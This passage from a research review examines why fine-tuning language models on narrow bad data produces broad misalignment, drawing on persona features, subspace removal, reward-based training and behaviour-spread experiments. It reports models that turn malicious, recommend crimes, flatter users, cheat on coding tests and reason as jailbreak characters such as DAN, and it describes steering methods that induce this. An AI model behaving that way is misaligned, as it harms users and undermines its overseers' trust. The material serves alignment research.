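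The comparison supports the idea that pretraining on English made the task easier, but Rytting and Wingate don't report how many examples each version needed. The invented words probably also split into more tokens than the English ones, which would make the gibberish sentences longer. The control changed the words but kept the rule, so it tests whether familiar language helps, not whether T5 already had a concept of containment.

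*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether models learn the correct names for these two disturbances more easily than swapped names. The experiments applied one of the disturbances to a model's activations and used examples in the prompt to teach the model to name it. Some models could learn the swapped names, but less well or more slowly than the correct ones. Because a model might favour one arrangement of any two labels, the experiments also swapped meaningless labels, such as X and Y. Qwen3-32B showed an advantage only for the correct names, which suggests that it already had some link between each name and its disturbance. The examples were in prompts, so fine-tuning might give different results.

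Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's comparison did involve fine-tuning, with the same model, format and training run for every fact. But they could not assign latent knowledge at random, and the terms the model partly knew may have been easier for other reasons. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after they adjusted for how common the terms and numbers were in medical writing. Every fact in the study was an arbitrary pairing, though, so it compares known pairings with unknown ones rather than a natural concept with an arbitrary rule.

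A control for personas is harder to design, because a persona has to affect answers on subjects the training didn't cover, and a random list of traits doesn't predict those answers. One solution would be to make both rules depend on the user. In one dataset, the model gives harmful advice to users who say they are its owner's rivals and good advice to friends. In the other, it gives harmful advice to users whose names begin with A to M and good advice to the rest. Every request would mention both a name and a relationship, so the two datasets could share the same requests and the same numbers of good and bad answers. If the model learned the rule about rivals from 20 examples but needed 2,000 to learn the rule about names, that would be good evidence that it already had something like a spiteful character to draw on.

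## Do measurements inside the network show an existing concept being reused?

A matched control can show that a model learned one rule faster than another because it already had something that helped, but not what that something was or whether the trained model is using it.

The breadth of the new behaviour is stronger evidence of reuse than the number of training examples. The bad car maintenance advice in OpenAI's training data told drivers not to worry about flickering dashboard lights, for instance, so the link from that advice to bank robbery must have come from the model, whether the training took sixty examples or six thousand. But breadth alone doesn't prove that the link was a concept such as malice, because general damage to a model could also affect its answers on every subject.

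Measurements inside the network can help distinguish these explanations. To show that fine-tuning reused a concept, researchers need to find a representation of the concept in the pretrained model, then show that fine-tuning makes it more active and that changing its activity changes the behaviour.

### A dictionary of features from pretraining

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their sparse autoencoder on activity recorded from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining documents. This model had been through pretraining only. The autoencoder gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on any one token.

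They then ran the ordinary, post-trained GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the same 44 test questions. For each feature, they calculated how much more active it was in the misaligned versions, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

An increase in a feature could be a side effect, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o by adding each of the 1,000 features in turn. They took the 40 that produced the most misalignment and strengthened each as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. They also subtracted features from the misaligned models. Ten features had the most control over misalignment in both directions. The researchers interpreted these ten only after selecting them, mainly by reading the texts that activate them most. The toxic persona feature was the strongest. Several others represent sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately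 terrible advice.

Since the dictionary comes from the base model, each feature in it describes something the model represented before any post-training. This is better evidence about pretraining than any of the example counts for persona shifts. However, the method can describe a change only in terms of old features, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning also created new ones. The subtraction test partly addresses this limitation by showing that much of the bad behaviour depends on an old feature.

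Picking the best ten features out of 2.1 million also risks finding flukes, especially since the same questions were used to choose and test them. Replication is the best protection. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that, in four smaller open models, bad fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and "jailbreak" personas, which are characters users ask a chatbot to play so that it will ignore its rules. It weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. Adding a single feature to well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

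Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen the toxic persona feature. They added the feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. When the model is trained on wrong advice, strengthening the feature therefore lowers the loss that gradient descent minimizes. The test comes close to directly measuring the evidence per example, because it compares the probability of the same answers with and without the persona.

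The toxic persona feature can also show when a model has become misaligned without adopting a different persona. GPT-4o became slightly misaligned after as few as five steps of training on human-written data, or 320 examples at the team's usual batch size of 64. But the feature hardly moved, and misalignment rose and fell with incoherence. Both problems were smaller after training on some of the same data lightly reworded by GPT-4o. The likely cause was that unfamiliar text disrupted the model, not that a malicious persona was extremely easy to elicit, as one might have concluded from the small number of examples.

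"The toxic persona" oversimplifies what the misaligned models have in common. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. If training on bad advice selects a character, that character is probably a mixture of several that the model already represents.

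### How much can a reward specify?

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, and a version of it without safety training, on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance. Another OpenAI model, o1, graded the answers, with instructions to reward inaccurate advice or insecure code. One run, on health advice, collapsed without earning a high reward. In the other runs, misalignment increased as the models learned to earn the reward.

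The argument that misalignment is easy to specify rests on how little information each reward carries, but the training involved many rewards. If the model answered each of the 6,000 questions once and received a pass or a fail, the rewards could carry up to 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, which is enough for a paragraph describing a villain. Reinforcement learning usually collects several answers to each question. With 16 answers each, the limit would be 96,000 bits, or about 2,000 words of plain text, and graded scores could carry more. Reinforcement learning also took substantially more steps than ordinary fine-tuning to produce misalignment. So the number of rewards alone doesn't show that the shift was easy to specify.

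What the grader rewarded matters more than how many bits the rewards could carry. Its instructions concerned accuracy and security, so an incompetent adviser would have scored as well as a malicious one. The rewards pushed the model away from accurate answers but did little to favor malice over incompetence, so the tendency toward malice most likely came from the model. The grader might have contributed by scoring flamboyantly bad answers higher, and one could check for this by having it grade incompetent and malicious answers that are equally inaccurate.

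The models' written reasoning supports this reading. Before training, o3-mini's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT. After training, the reasoning of models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described the model as playing a "bad boy", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"). AntiGPT and DAN are characters from well-known jailbreak prompts. The reward was a numerical score and couldn't have supplied these names, so the models must have learned about the characters earlier, in pretraining or post-training.

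The version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. The team saw no such difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written answers. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns only from answers it produces itself. If so, even a shift that needs few rewards partly reflects which answers the model could already produce easily after post-training.

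### A subspace found before fine-tuning

OpenAI's team found the toxic persona by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf worked in the opposite order with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, recording the candidate structure before testing whether it controlled misalignment.

The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read the answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the network's activity while reading it had to come from the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields, including computer code. For each field, the four directions that best captured the differences formed a subspace, a small set of directions within the 5,120 dimensions of the model's activity.

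The persona subspaces from different fields had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and two random subspaces would score 0.0008. The subspace from a similar comparison of writing styles overlapped with the persona subspace by only 0.18. So the model had a fairly general representation of a reckless speaker, mostly separate from its representation of how formal the writing was.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while deleting, at every step, whatever part of its activity lay along these directions.

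| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Bad fine-tuning, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Bad fine-tuning, random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strengths | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

At least 98% of the answers in the last row were coherent, and adding a random direction of the same strength produced no misalignment. Activating these directions could therefore make the original model broadly malicious, which is the strongest sense in which a persona can be "already there".

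The removal result is harder to interpret because the removal also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.90 to zero. If a model never learns to give bad medical advice, it isn't surprising that it doesn't become malicious in other areas. The model could still learn a harmless task after the same removal, but Nadaf measured both kinds of learning with the same alignment rating as the main result, and doesn't treat the harmless task as independent evidence. The removal might have deleted either a misaligned persona or the ability to represent any bad character. The random subspace may also be too weak a control, because it matched the persona subspace in size but not in how much of the model's normal activity passed through it.

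Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, its misalignment fell by only 36%. Fine-tuning may have created other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

Another experiment blocked changes to the model's weights along these directions but left its activity alone. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. One explanation is that fine-tuning only needs to change what activates the subspace, not rebuild it. However, this result is only roughly comparable with the other removal because this experiment trained fewer parts of the network.

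The first training step on insecure code already pointed towards misaligned answers, but this is weaker evidence. The step's similarity to the direction that would raise the probability of those answers fastest was 0.019, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. However, ordinary chat scored 0.023, and insecure code with the connection between requests and answers destroyed scored 0.032. Insecure code pointed further towards misaligned answers than the same code written for teaching in 69% of the question groups, and the difference was about 7% of the movement the two had in common. The measurement also concerned the probability of misaligned answers, not the persona subspace, so it doesn't show that the first step used that subspace.

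These results all come from one post-trained model, and the persona subspace overlaps considerably with a direction that tracks how strongly the model acts as the Assistant. Removing only the part of the subspace unrelated to that direction still brought misalignment to zero, so damage to the Assistant doesn't explain the result. But post-training could have created or sharpened the contrast between reckless and careful speakers. Nadaf does not determine where the contrast came from and suggests repeating the extraction on the base model.

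Drake and Eberstadt provide some evidence from the same family of models. They report that a base model can contain a misalignment direction without coherently acting on it. LoRA fine-tuning moved models towards this direction and full fine-tuning moved them away, which fits the much lower misalignment they saw with full fine-tuning. They also found that misalignment was associated with moving towards a specific persona, not with moving back towards the state before post-training.

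According to Nadaf, removing a persona direction also reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's models at two other sizes. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the persona being pushed below its normal level. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

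### Is distance from the training data enough?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that the spread of misalignment can be predicted from how similar a question is to the training data, so there is no need to talk of an evil persona. The researchers chose 822 real questions from chatbot users that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each question and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the answers were.

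Questions further from the training data got less evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicts the order perfectly. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

These figures make individual questions look more predictable than they are, because the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-performing layer for each combination. In three of the four datasets, questions close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gave the model more opportunity to answer harmfully. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem, and distance from the training data still predicted the spread there.

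Distance and an existing concept can both be part of the explanation. Distance predicts where a model will misbehave, and a persona is meant to explain what the misbehaviour consists of and why it is coherent. A model could reuse an existing concept of malice and apply it most strongly in situations that resemble its training. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes did something like this when it gave harmful answers to a bored user on a fishing trip but not to ordinary questions.

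The distance results do count against a complete change of character. For comparison, the researchers prompted the original models to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.08 with prompting, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models on the same questions. But the prompted models varied widely. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B, and the Olmo figure was about the same as after fine-tuning. So prompting and fine-tuning clearly differ in some models but not in all.

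The paper also disputes an earlier claim that misaligned models share one internal direction. For each model, the researchers computed a direction by taking the difference between its average activity on misaligned answers and on aligned answers. They then compared these directions across training sets. A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Starting model | Training sets compared | Average similarity |
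|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and artistic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Models trained on data in similar formats share a misalignment direction, but it doesn't carry over to every format. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%, whereas removing a universal misalignment direction would have lowered it.

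This limits how far one can generalise from Nadaf's finding of a 0.90 similarity between the internal changes in three misaligned models, which were trained on medical, financial and sports advice in the same format. It is harder to reconcile with the finding by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that the toxic persona feature became more active after training on insecure code as well as on advice. The two results might be compatible if a direction computed from a model's answers mixes malice with format, while a sparse autoencoder can separate them. Wang and colleagues also found that the model trained on code had the most unusual combination of active features.

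Shared locations are weaker evidence of reuse than shared directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the separate units of a network's attention components, by their involvement in misalignment, and three of the top five were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. A network could use one head for different purposes after different training, so the paper separately tested whether heads in the same place do the same job.

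### Damage to the model's repertoire

Bad fine-tuning may also make a model worse at keeping characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by having models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, while filling in a questionnaire about morality. Each character answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared four models before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

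Training on insecure code pushed the answers toward the extremes. GPT-4o's characters chose 0 or 5 in 19% of their answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The answers also became less stable when the same character got the same question again. A measure of stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. When answers varied, they mostly differed by one point after secure code but often by two or more after insecure code.

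The models hadn't simply become less capable. None scored detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed instructions perfectly on a task that required the same kind of one-digit answer.

Costa and Vicente looked for a matching change inside Qwen3-235B by recording its activity as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. They calculated how many directions the model effectively used to tell the characters apart. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of the drop were specific to insecure code. The number would not have changed if fine-tuning had moved every character towards malice by the same amount.

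This modestly supports collapse. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point, and it came from one training run of each kind. Qwen3 also wrote rather incoherent answers after both kinds of training, so it may be a poor model for studying a change of character. Selecting a persona could also reduce the number of directions, because it needn't change every character equally. For example, a malicious persona might change a nurse more than a pirate.

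Their comparison with openly toxic characters fits the idea of selection less well. When the original models played such characters, they rated care and fairness as unimportant. But most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral value highly, including those two. A villain who lies about its values might also answer this way, however.

Costa and Vicente accept that collapse and selection can happen together. To test whether selection can happen without collapse, they propose fine-tuning on harmful data while penalising changes in how the model plays other characters. If the Assistant still turned malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

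### How fast a behaviour is learned and how far it spreads

An example count combines two things that can vary separately, namely how quickly a model picks up a behaviour on the training subject and how much of it spreads to other subjects. The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found between a persona's rates on the two kinds of subject pulls them apart. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the number of passes and other settings. For each pair of subjects, such as medicine and do-it-yourself repairs, the line has the form

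Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time will then give unsafe repair advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to 31%, and if the medical rate is 98%, the repair rate is about 50%.

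The line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs of subjects plotted together. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. The typical prediction explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. There were exceptions. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, unsafe behaviour spread from extreme sports to medicine much less than in the other models.

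Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line. Suppose two models share the line in the example, but one learns twice as fast from each medical answer. The faster model will reach 31% unsafe repair advice after about half as many examples, even though malice is no more closely linked to repairs in that model. A researcher comparing example counts would wrongly conclude that the faster model had a more available persona. The slope β is a better measure of how strongly the two subjects are connected.

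Schreiber and Goldstein observed that DeepSeek-V3.1 learned almost all of its insecure coding before it showed any misalignment elsewhere. A low starting point on the line would also produce this delay. Nobody has fitted such a line to insecure code, so this explanation is a guess.

The slope depends on which layers the training changes, so it doesn't measure only what pretraining put in the model. For spread from medicine to repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, changing the size of the LoRA update or penalising large weights changed the slope by at most 0.13. The slope declined steadily with depth, but steering worked best in the middle layers. These results haven't yet been reconciled, because the slope might be expected to be steepest where the model's representation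 of unsafe behaviour is easiest to activate.

Models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, regardless of which layers were trained. They may already have had a general concept of flattery, or praise may be easy to add to any answer. This comparison measures how far the behaviour spreads, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the training changes by default

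Behaviour trained under one prompt can also appear under others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training that changes the default persona should affect behaviour under every prompt, while training that changes a local persona should mostly affect behaviour under the prompts that bring it out.

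Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. They trained each model on each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation), producing 120 fine-tuned models. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. To measure how far each prompt was from the default persona, they compared the original model's internal activity with and without that prompt on 10,000 web texts.

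The further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread. This distance, which could be measured before any fine-tuning, correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers also replaced parts of the fine-tuned models' activity with activity from the original models. They found that narrow behaviours depended more on the part of the text containing the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on the markers that introduce every answer, whatever the prompt.

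When a fine-tuned behaviour spreads across prompts, that is much weaker evidence of a latent concept than when training spreads to different kinds of behaviour, as when a model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank. A model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under many other prompts. Pretraining probably had not given it a goblin-loving character to select, and it only had to attach a new habit to its default persona.

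How far a behaviour spreads also depends on earlier training. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer ordinary web text under a playful-persona prompt as it would by default, then taught it new behaviours under that prompt. Without the earlier training, flattery was 26.0 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others; with it, the gap was 5.6 points. The gap for cheating fell from 18.5 points to zero, while the gap for goblins changed less, from 61.9 to 51.3. When they instead trained the playful persona to answer like an amnesiac one, which moved it only part of the way towards the default, the flattery gap fell to 14.0. The later training was the same each time, so a new behaviour can spread very differently in two models with the same pretraining, depending on how a developer trained them in between.
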